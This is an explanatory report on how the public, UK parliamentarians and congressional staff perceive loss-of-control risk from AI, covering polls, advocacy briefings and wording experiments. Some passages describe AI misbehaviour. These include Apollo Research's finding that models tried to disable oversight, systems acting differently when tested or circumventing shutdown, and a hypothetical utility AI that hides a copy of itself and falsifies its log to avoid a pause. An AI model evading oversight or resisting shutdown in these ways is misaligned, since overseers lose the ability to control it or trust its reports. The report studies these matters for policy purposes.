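*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) measured dread and newness, which the German study did not. Both measures are needed to place AI on the two-factor map of hazards. In April 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Italian workers online, about half of them in information technology (IT). The workers rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk, then on five scales related to dread and four related to the unknown factor. An Italian IT company that employs one of the researchers funded the study.

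| Hazard (average rating, 1 to 7) | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored by far the highest on the unknown factor and in the middle on dread. Both scores were above the midpoint of 4, and the usual reading of the psychometric paradigm predicts the most alarm about hazards that are high on both factors. Yet the workers rated AI the second least risky of the seven hazards, well below posting personal information on social media.

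Differences among individual workers are consistent with this. Those who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards. How unfamiliar they found AI was almost unrelated to how risky they rated it (−0.05). The 1978 ratings showed the same pattern. The Italian results are therefore evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity adds to alarm about AI, but they do not show that it reduces alarm.

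It is doubtful how far this applies to loss of control, because the workers rated a much milder hazard, which the questionnaire defined as AI that creates text, images and videos, with ChatGPT among its examples. The list also mixed everyday activities with crimes. Internet browsing and social media are fairer comparisons for generative AI than malware, phishing and theft, because it is a tool people choose to use and isn't harmful by definition. The workers rated AI between browsing and social media for overall risk and above both for dread.

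Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of answers. All four groups rated AI as the least familiar hazard, including the one whose members claimed the most expertise in cybersecurity. IT workers were still more inclined than other workers to think they were safer from digital threats than people of the same age and expertise.

### How the wording changes the answer

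In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents to prompted questions like this one only have to react to a danger the pollster has already named. Other prompted questions that fall also drew majorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of those polled saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

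The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of extinction risks, asks Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It then counts the people who name AI or something similar, such as robots or computers. Otto, who reports the results for the group, puts the share at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 participants, the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the increase from 7% to 24% is too large to be chance. Otto calls the method rough, because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and gives more weight to the upward trend than to the 24% figure.

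The two surveys drew on different samples and measured different things, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap between 73% and 24% to prompting. Someone quite concerned about AI could still fill all three places with nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and someone who lists AI third might consider extinction too improbable to worry about. Still, the unprompted question is closer to measuring salience, and by that measure the danger occurs to a minority of people.

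Answers to prompted questions may also reflect a general mood about AI. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, asked about concern over AI without naming a danger, and 80% said they were concerned. The share who said "very concerned" was 38% in both March and September, when the question was about human survival. Six months of news separate the two polls, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if many respondents were reporting how they feel about AI in general.

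People seem less afraid of autonomous AI when they are asked to compare it with other dangers. In the same September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The German public and experts both rated criminal misuse the riskiest of the 71 scenarios, and the national security practitioners put misuse by adversaries well ahead of people ceding agency to AI. These groups differ in nationality, expertise and occupation, so the greater concern about human misuse seems fairly robust. Its cause is less clear. Criminals and hostile states have often misused technology before, so people may be judging by precedent, but they may also find it easier to attribute harmful intentions to a person than to a machine.

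Concern about AI drops further when people are asked to name their top political issues. The American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. Only about 2% did both, so most of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs.

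The title's claim that these voters don't care is too strong, because the poll let them name only two issues. Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, suggested that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. This is a version of the hypothesis that a lack of precedent reduces concern, which the poll is consistent with but did not test.

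Questions about importance also let respondents call every goal important, whereas a legislature with a few weeks of floor time has to choose among them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

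### What public ratings can show about policymakers

In the German study, members of the public rated loss of control as more likely and riskier than the academic experts did. A lack of technical training evidently doesn't make the idea seem absurd by itself, so it is a poor explanation for officials' indifference. An official who consulted academics like those surveyed might have been reassured. If so, the official's low concern would reflect trust in expert advice, and a more vivid description of the danger might do little to change it.

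But public ratings don't measure what any official thinks. Officials have advisers, party positions and limited jurisdictions, and they judge whether a problem is theirs to solve as well as how bad it is. A county commissioner could share all of the public's fears about AI and still have no reason to put it on the agenda if they expect no decisions about it to come before the county. Timing is another limitation, since the German and Italian ratings both predate the incidents and warnings of 2026.

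The polls may be more useful as evidence of political pressure on officials. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A legislator could reasonably infer that voting for such standards carries little electoral risk. The legislator could also infer from the 6% who rank AI among their top two issues that few voters will punish inaction. Someone who drew both conclusions would have good reason to express concern about AI but little reason to spend much time on it.

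## What came up when advocates briefed UK parliamentarians

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It has explained loss of control to lawmakers in hundreds of face-to-face conversations. These can show where a politician's reasoning stops, which polls don't. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes her meetings with UK parliamentarians as a ControlAI policy advisor between late 2024 and mid-May 2025.

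### The briefings and the request

Just over a third of the people she briefed were members of Parliament (MPs), a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to others without an introduction and followed up persistently. She estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used ChatGPT or similar programs for small tasks, such as help with a speech.

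Briefings took about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. They showed the parliamentarian a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by prominent AI scientists and company chiefs, then explained what worried the signatories. Developers do not program an AI system's behavior line by line, nobody fully understands the systems that training produces, and companies are making them more autonomous.

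ControlAI then asked lawmakers to publicly support its own short statement, which García Martínez reproduces in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialized AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met had signed it.

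By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. More than 100 parliamentarians supported the statement by then, and the number reached 125 in early May. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany by August. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the group often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence.

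### Beliefs that break the causal chain

Unlike a mental-models interviewer, García Martínez explained the danger before noting the reactions. She also had a particular reason to remember beliefs that made it harder to get a signature, and she did not publish how often each belief came up.

Still, when people said only "that won't happen", she pressed them for the belief behind it, and she had enough meetings to hear most of the common beliefs. If each of 70 parliamentarians had a one-in-ten chance of voicing a given belief, the chance of never hearing it would be 0.9<sup>70</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. Her notes are therefore better evidence that these beliefs exist than of how common they are.

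The table matches the beliefs to a causal chain for loss of control. The chain follows the six-step scenario described earlier but covers companies and governments in more detail, because an expert's diagram has to include everyone who could prevent the harm.

| Link in the chain | Belief that gets in the way | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can do long, important tasks on their own | ChatGPT is only good for chicken recipes | A staffer; similar views were fairly common |
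| Training produces behavior that nobody programmed | Software does what its engineers wrote | Implied by parliamentarians' surprise |
| A system deceives people or resists them because this serves its goal | Only a conscious or evil system would scheme | "Some people" |
| The company carries on despite the danger | The board would stop it | One parliamentarian |
| Attempts to shut the system down fail | Someone can pull the plug | People in general, according to a peer |
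| No law prevents any of this | Regulation is hopeless anyway | Some of those briefed |
| (Expert testimony for the whole chain) | Company chiefs are hyping their product | Some parliamentarians |

The staffer's remark about recipes stops the argument at its first step. It is a natural conclusion for someone whose most memorable example of AI is a bad recipe. García Martínez often jokes that a robot doing one backflip gives people a better intuition for what is coming than any polished pitch.

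The second belief came to light indirectly, when parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer has programmed an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown when it does so. People who assume that software does what its engineers wrote will probably look for a culprit or a coding error, and expect that someone can fix it.

Some people thought that a system has to be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez answers that a system can scheme because it correctly infers that its developer's intended strategy isn't the best one for its own long-term goals. Some national security practitioners in the 2026 survey also seemed to think that scheming requires consciousness or malice. But the German public rated uncontrollable AI as more likely than conscious AI, so this misconception may be less widespread than the first two.

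One parliamentarian accepted that a company might develop an AI system with unacceptable risks, but said that boards exist to stop that. Because this belief is about boards rather than computers, a better explanation of neural networks would not have helped. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they don't.

Some parliamentarians pointed out that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how they could manage something as powerful as AI. Believing that regulation is hopeless makes disaster look more likely but action less worthwhile. Someone who believes this could accept every step of a loss-of-control scenario and worry about it, yet give it no priority. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. That is a good argument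 for acting early, but it doesn't show that a government that failed with social media would succeed with AI.

Another parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A lawmaker can press for better bus service in a constituency, but has no obvious way to stop a company on another continent from training an AI system. After that meeting, she began raising possible next steps earlier in her conversations.

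Suspicion of company chiefs weakens testimony that a nontechnical listener may rely on for every step of the loss-of-control argument. The suspicion is reasonable, since chiefs who warn that their product could end civilization are also advertising how powerful it is. García Martínez calls it a fair concern. She points to people with less to gain, including Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks; and employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly.

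It matters a great deal which link a listener doubts, because the disaster requires all of them. Suppose a minister gives five of the six links a 90% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, but gives the link about company boards only 5%. The chance of the whole chain is then

0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.05 ≈ 0.03.

A briefing that made the minister certain of one of the other five links would raise the overall probability only to about 0.033. Raising the doubtful link from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 0.30. One question about boards might therefore change this minister's mind even if a well-made presentation on AI capabilities had almost no effect.

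### What the briefers think worked

García Martínez gives most weight to the one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Its signatories agree that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with pandemics and nuclear war. If she opens a meeting by saying herself that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how, and she has to prove the claim without any standing as an expert. If she instead hands over the list of signatories, the listener sees Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there. The listener then wants to know what worries these people, and she can begin explaining.

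For loss of control, she similarly cites Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. This shows British legislators that a minister can say such a thing in public without embarrassment.

A nontechnical person is sensible to rely on experts, but their conclusion depends on which experts they hear from. The academics in the German survey, for example, would have been more reassuring than the signatories. A list of names also doesn't explain any of the links, so someone persuaded by it may have no answer when the next visitor brings a different list.

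The comparison with bridges, drugs and aircraft avoids this problem because listeners don't need an opinion about how AI might go wrong. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must complete several phases of testing, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The argument is that AI is comparable to these high-risk industries and should meet strict safety standards too. Even someone who thinks only a conscious machine would scheme can agree that developers should demonstrate safety first. Critics can reply that AI is not comparable, for example because engineers know what loads a bridge will face and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. García Martínez also found that the conversation could drift to bridges and not return to AI.

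García Martínez recommends using one concrete result to explain the step in which a system resists its developers. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2024 that AI models in artificial tests sometimes tried to disable oversight that conflicted with a goal they had been given. Apollo made a video about the result that lasts under two minutes, and García Martínez also refers to an article in *The Times*, which shows that a mainstream newspaper took it seriously. She thinks such examples only partly help people grasp the danger. Her experience fits the hypothesis that abstractness reduces concern, but she didn't compare meetings with and without the example.

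She also avoids technical terms and explains how AI systems work before she mentions scheming. Parliamentarians have to justify their positions to constituents and colleagues, so she wants arguments they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." Another is that companies are developing agents as well as tools. Several experiments have separately tested this kind of language.

At least one peer did repeat the conclusion, but explained it with a film. In a House of Lords debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), the peer said that people talk about pulling the plug but AI systems "simply would not allow us" to do so. The peer then recommended *Ex Machina*, in which, by the peer's account, an AI stops people from shutting it down. The conclusion about the fifth link is right, but the peer gave no reason why a real system would resist. People who worried about global warming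 but blamed the hole in the ozone layer made a similar mistake. A legislator who imagines a willful machine may look for signs of consciousness or malice and neglect how companies train and supervise their systems.

### What a signature is evidence of

One in three is a high rate for a statement that experienced people thought nobody would sign. But ControlAI had no control group, so it is unclear how many of these parliamentarians would have signed after an email alone. Some evidently needed no briefing. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a second author, explains that ControlAI's later success rate of about 48.5% excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before the meeting started. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings by May 2026 had been first briefings of people who did not yet support the campaign, that rate would give only about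 78 signatures. The other 47 or so of the 125 supporters must have signed some other way.

Attendance was also voluntary. Miotti writes that ControlAI began by sending unsolicited messages to all UK lawmakers, and ControlAI says it has briefed just over 150 UK parliamentarians. The House of Commons alone has 650 members. People who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation.

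If both rates count signatures in the same way, the rise from one in three to almost one in two implies that about 60% of the parliamentarians briefed after May 2025 signed. Better explanations could account for some of the increase, but García Martínez aims to keep about 80% of her pitch the same, and she describes several other changes. Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and others found it easier to join people they trusted. More constituents wrote to their MPs. Sexualized deepfakes made the harms of AI harder to ignore, even though they are largely unrelated to loss of control. A parliamentarian may therefore have signed in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with the argument.

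The assessment by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The comparison looks less favorable if it includes only MPs. ControlAI had recruited about 46 of them in sixteen months, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, averaged the same over five and a half years, and the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, averaged more than seven. Keeping pace with a climate campaign is still impressive for a cause that was almost unknown in Parliament when ControlAI began, and it suggests that talk of extinction does not automatically drive politicians away.

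The statement commits its signatories to fairly little. The word "extinction" appears only in a sentence about what other people have said, and the statement does not mention misalignment or loss of control. Someone who rejected most of the causal chain could honestly sign because they wanted the government to keep its promise to regulate AI, or because they feared what a hostile state would do with a very powerful system.

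In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said that companies are racing toward superintelligence while acknowledging that it could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that the UK was being left behind in AI development and wanted serious investment in British AI, a position that many people worried about extinction would find odd. Des Browne, a former defense secretary who has also signed, makes a more developed case. He argues that a prohibition should be possible because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne, 2026).

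Speeches are an imperfect guide to what politicians understand, because politicians often have help with them. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked the writer of a book on superintelligence and two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help preparing for it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Signing a warning does not always lead to support for legislation. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign began, according to lgonza. Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on them. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a POLITICO article, reports him saying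 that being scared was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. A list of signatories does not explain how AI would cause that harm.

Some British supporters have gone further than signing. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of the bill. In May, 93 members of the two houses had supported the much milder statement, so asking for a ban put off far fewer people than one might expect. The government nevertheless said the bill was not the right approach, and according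 to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills of this type very rarely become law.

### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

An earlier account from Washington, Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, describes a similarly open reception but far fewer results. Akash recalls 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, when he was working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety. He had helped draft the center's extinction statement and used it in meetings once it was public. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or correspondents, fairly junior staff who had answered a mass email.

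Akash expected the staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no strong prior opinion, and many could readily see how AI might threaten global security. Some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. This counts against the suggestion that practical people stop listening when AI risk reminds them of film robots. For these staffers, as for the peer who cited *Ex Machina*, a film seems to have made the danger easier to believe in. But they were all willing to discuss the subject, and skeptics who thought of Skynet may not have replied to the email.

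Concern seldom led to plans to act. Staffers told Akash they were glad someone was working on the problem, but did not intend to work on it themselves or expect their member of Congress to do so. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. That is between 6% and 8% of his meetings. This figure is not comparable to ControlAI's one in three, because Akash judged people's commitment and influence, while ControlAI counted signatures on a statement that took a minute to read.

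The meetings also say less about loss of control than their number suggests. Akash included it in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point, which he later regretted. Staffers were often more interested in deepfakes, or in how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, much as the British parliamentarian asked what to do next. In both countries the advocates concluded that they should have arrived with something specific for lawmakers to do. (Both accounts also mention how little time offices have, which could explain inaction without any failure to perceive the risk.)

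Akash warns that these meetings are hard to judge because politeness makes politicians and their staff unlikely to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. García Martínez, who recommends his account to her readers, says much the same. Advocates may not have heard the objection that matters most here, that the whole scenario sounds absurd, because it is the rudest one to raise.

### What a mental-models study of lawmakers would need

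A study designed to find these beliefs would start with a causal diagram from specialists who disagree, including academics who doubt that AI will escape human control and researchers who expect it to. The diagram should also mark the points where boards, regulators and legislatures could step in. Otherwise, interviewers might record a reasonable disagreement as a misconception.

The interviewers should want nothing from the lawmakers, and should invite a random sample instead of people who volunteer for a briefing on AI risk. They would begin with a broad question about what AI might do, and bring up loss of control only after the lawmaker had mentioned it or run out of things to say. Two people would then separately compare each transcript with the diagram, to check that they agreed on what the lawmaker believed.

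About thirty interviews would probably reveal the common beliefs, but would be too few to estimate how many lawmakers hold each one. If three of thirty randomly chosen lawmakers trusted company boards to stop a dangerous project, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A confidential questionnaire for a few hundred lawmakers would narrow that range. It should also measure separately whether they know about loss-of-control scenarios, find them plausible, worry about them and treat them as a priority, since a signature doesn't distinguish among these.

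The last stage would test an explanation that addresses the most common gaps. Advocates could do much of this themselves. ControlAI contacted many more parliamentarians than it met, so it could have sent its invitations in random order and compared signatures from those already invited and those still waiting. Colleagues talk to one another, which would make the difference somewhat harder to see. In a short follow-up some months later, advocates could ask lawmakers in both groups to explain why a company might fail to shut down its own AI system. The answers would show whether the briefings had taught them anything about the danger.

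## Describing AI as an agent with goals of its own

Describing an AI system as an agent, with verbs such as "want" and "deceive", could make loss of control sound like science fiction and lead people to dismiss it. It could instead alarm them, if people fear enemies more than accidents.

### Why a scheming machine might sound absurd or frightening

The first prediction draws on research into mind perception, or how people attribute mental capacities to others. In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds on two dimensions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarizes these as agency (capacities such as planning, remembering and self-control) and experience (feelings such as pain, fear and joy). People gave a robot moderate agency but little experience. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025),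 they rated a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, and about level with a dead person for experience. In a later study of eight real systems, including Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, people rated every system below a frog for agency.

Loss-of-control scenarios require a system that can plan, but not one that can feel. People could therefore accept the scenarios whatever they believe about machine feelings, but in practice they don't separate planning from feeling. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Americans read about an invented assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion acted independently and could change its own goals, and others read that it could not. The first group rated its capacity to feel and sense about 30 points higher on a scale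 from 0 to 100. An official who hears that an AI system "wants" to avoid shutdown might therefore picture a machine with feelings, decide that no such machine exists and reject the warning as well. Some British parliamentarians believe that only a conscious system would scheme, which fits this explanation.

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the best-known case for the second prediction in a 2006 *Los Angeles Times* essay about climate change, which appears on Random House's *Magic by Numbers*. Gilbert argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, one of which is an agent with intentions, and that global warming alarms people less than terrorism because it has no villain. As quoted in Status-Q's *If only gay sex caused global warming…*, he notes that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza,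 which kills hundreds of thousands, because an anthrax attack is deliberate and influenza is a natural accident.

The comparison between anthrax and influenza doesn't isolate the effect of intention, because anthrax is also much less familiar. Experiments on human wrongdoing do isolate it. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants who read that a person had bad intentions rated the harm at 4.49 on average, compared with 2.99 when they read nothing about intentions. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants gave punishments that averaged 54.5 in severity for deliberately hurting someone and 21.4 for doing so by accident. But participants in both were judging harm that had already happened, and wanting to punish someone is different from fearing what a machine may do in the future.

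### Experiments that change only the wording

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether humanlike descriptions affect people's trust in a product. They showed 954 people eight pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advice systems or two drones. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a mechanical one. Participants picked the product they would trust more for their own use. They chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the mechanical one 2,441 times, a 51 to 49 percent split that could easily be due to chance. The results varied by product. For example, people favored humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in one of the paper's two studies they preferred mechanical descriptions of drones.

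Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured fear of losing control directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, whereas trust in a shopping assistant is only weak evidence of it. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans without a computer science background read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in a humanlike version, which said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and a plain version, which said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom had read a separate packet of warnings about AI.

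Averaged over the two technologies, the wording made almost no difference to whether people agreed that they might lose control. On a five-point scale, agreement fell between the first and second sets of questions by about 0.52 points with humanlike language and 0.55 with plain language. The Bayes factor was 7.14, so the data were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size Hou and colleagues considered plausible. For language models alone, the result was inconclusive, with a difference of about 0.12 points toward greater concern. Humanlike wording also had no clear effect on whom people held responsible for harm.

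The subject of the articles mattered more than the verbs. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was more extreme than the first. It fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models, 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, and only 0.14 among those who read the warnings. Hou and colleagues called the effect of the warnings on this question inconclusive because they compared each reader's answers before and after reading. Comparing the groups instead suggests that the warnings made readers somewhat more concerned than neutral articles did.

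This is good evidence that routine humanlike language, such as saying that a model "learns" or "understands", doesn't alarm people much or put them off. It is weaker evidence about how people react when a danger is described as an agent, because the articles were neutral explainers and none of the humanlike packets described a system that deceives its developers to avoid shutdown.

### Experiments that change what the AI does

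Pauketat and colleagues changed Corion's abilities as well as the verbs. They ran four experiments with 2,702 people, three of which compared an autonomous Corion with a non-autonomous one. Participants rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations. In the first experiment, readers of the autonomous version gave ratings 0.28 standard deviations higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was about 0.24 standard deviations in the next comparison and a very small 0.11 in the last, which had the most participants.

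These results slightly favor the prediction of alarm over the prediction of dismissal. Support for banning advanced forms of AI did not change in any of the three comparisons, so even the people who saw more danger did not become more willing to act on it, though the questions covered bans on things like AI-enhanced humans, which have little to do with keeping a shutdown switch working. Describing Corion as able to feel had no consistent effect on perceived harm. A hostile system might well have frightened participants more, because Corion was harmless. In the example they read, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing arithmetic.

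Autonomy also increased people's sense that AI deserves decent treatment, an effect that neither prediction includes. In the first experiment, this effect was larger than the effect on perceived harm (0.44 standard deviations against 0.28). An advocate who describes a system as wanting to survive could make some listeners feel sorry for it.

The effects on blame are larger. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts. The experiment varied who had chosen the goal and the method. Just over 50 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

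| Version of the story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the method, readers shifted most of the blame from the user to the AI. Giving the AI a desire for power made no measurable further difference, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect of up to about ten points. Power-seeking is central to many warnings about loss of control, but these readers blamed the AI without it.

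*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that humanlike language could shift responsibility away from the organizations that build and run AI systems. The evidence is mixed. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real-life failures, such as an unfair vaccine schedule. On average they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. This is only a correlation, but in later experiments participants blamed the AI more when Joo gave it a name, a dog and a favorite film. Such details are a much stronger cue than the verbs Hou and colleagues changed, which may explain why changing the verbs had no effect on how people assigned responsibility.

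In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants judged the developer and the AI to be causes of the harm to about the same degree. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but hardly changed the blame on the AI, so people can blame both an AI and its developer.

Because nobody can fine or sue an AI system, it also matters who takes on the blame assigned to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that the law doesn't allow this and divided the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user rather than all of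 it to the company that had deployed the system. The experiment did not vary how the AI was described, but if describing it as an agent does increase the blame it receives, the company may not be the one that ends up paying.

All six research teams recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. No published experiment appears to have tested agent language on policymakers. None of the six teams measured whether people found a loss-of-control story too silly to take seriously, so the prediction that they would dismiss it remains almost untested.

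### One incident told three ways

Suppose a city-owned electricity company buys power using an AI system that its developers trained by penalizing shortages. Engineers send a command to pause the system for an update. The log lists the system as paused, but a copy on a backup server keeps buying power for nine days, at a cost of $4 million. A briefing for the city council could describe this in at least three ways.

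A description of AI as a scheming agent might read, "The AI wanted to keep buying power. When it learned about the pause, it hid a copy of itself on a backup server and lied in its log to the engineers."

*A malfunctioning product.* Because of a software defect, the pause command did not reach a duplicate process on a backup server, and the log displayed the wrong status.

Over two years, managers gradually handed control to the purchasing software. They stopped approving purchases, gave it access to the backup server and canceled the daily check of accounts. When the engineers tried to pause the software, it kept buying for nine days before anyone noticed.

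| Version | Implied cause | Who seems responsible | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming agent | A goal the system acquired in training | The AI, and the developer who trained it | Isolate the system, retrain it and test it for deception |
| Malfunctioning product | A defect in the pause command | The developer, as the seller of a faulty product | Repair the software and claim compensation |
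| Gradual handover | Management decisions | The company's managers and the council that oversees them | Restore approvals and daily checks, and limit the system's access |

Gilbert's argument implies that the first version would alarm the council most and the third least, much as national security practitioners ranked ceding agency to AI below misuse by adversaries. Yet councilors can do the most about the third, since they oversee the managers but have no say in how a developer trains its models. The third version can also be true alongside either of the others, because poor supervision can make both a defect and a scheme more harmful.

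The first two versions lead to different expectations about the repair. A corrected pause command should work if the cause was an ordinary defect, but if the system had learned to prevent anything that might cause a shortage, it may find another way around the corrected command. A council that has heard only the defect version will probably consider the matter closed once the developer has sent a patch.

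### Whether mechanical language hides the danger

The main objection to describing AI only as a product that malfunctions is that words like "defect" and "glitch" leave out the tendency of some systems to work around obstacles, which distinguishes loss of control from other software problems. Some AI systems have changed their behavior when they detected a test or circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A worn brake doesn't perform better during an inspection or resist being replaced. On this view, a verb like "scheme" may wrongly suggest that a system has feelings, but it gives a better idea of what the system could do next.

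The reply is that a listener can understand the tendency without any theory of machine minds. People who play chess against a computer expect it to answer each of their moves, and few of them think it hates losing. Someone describing the power company case could likewise explain that the developers trained the system to avoid shortages, that a pause makes a shortage more likely, and that the system may therefore get around a repaired pause command too. This would warn the council that a patch may not be enough, without mentioning desires or lies.

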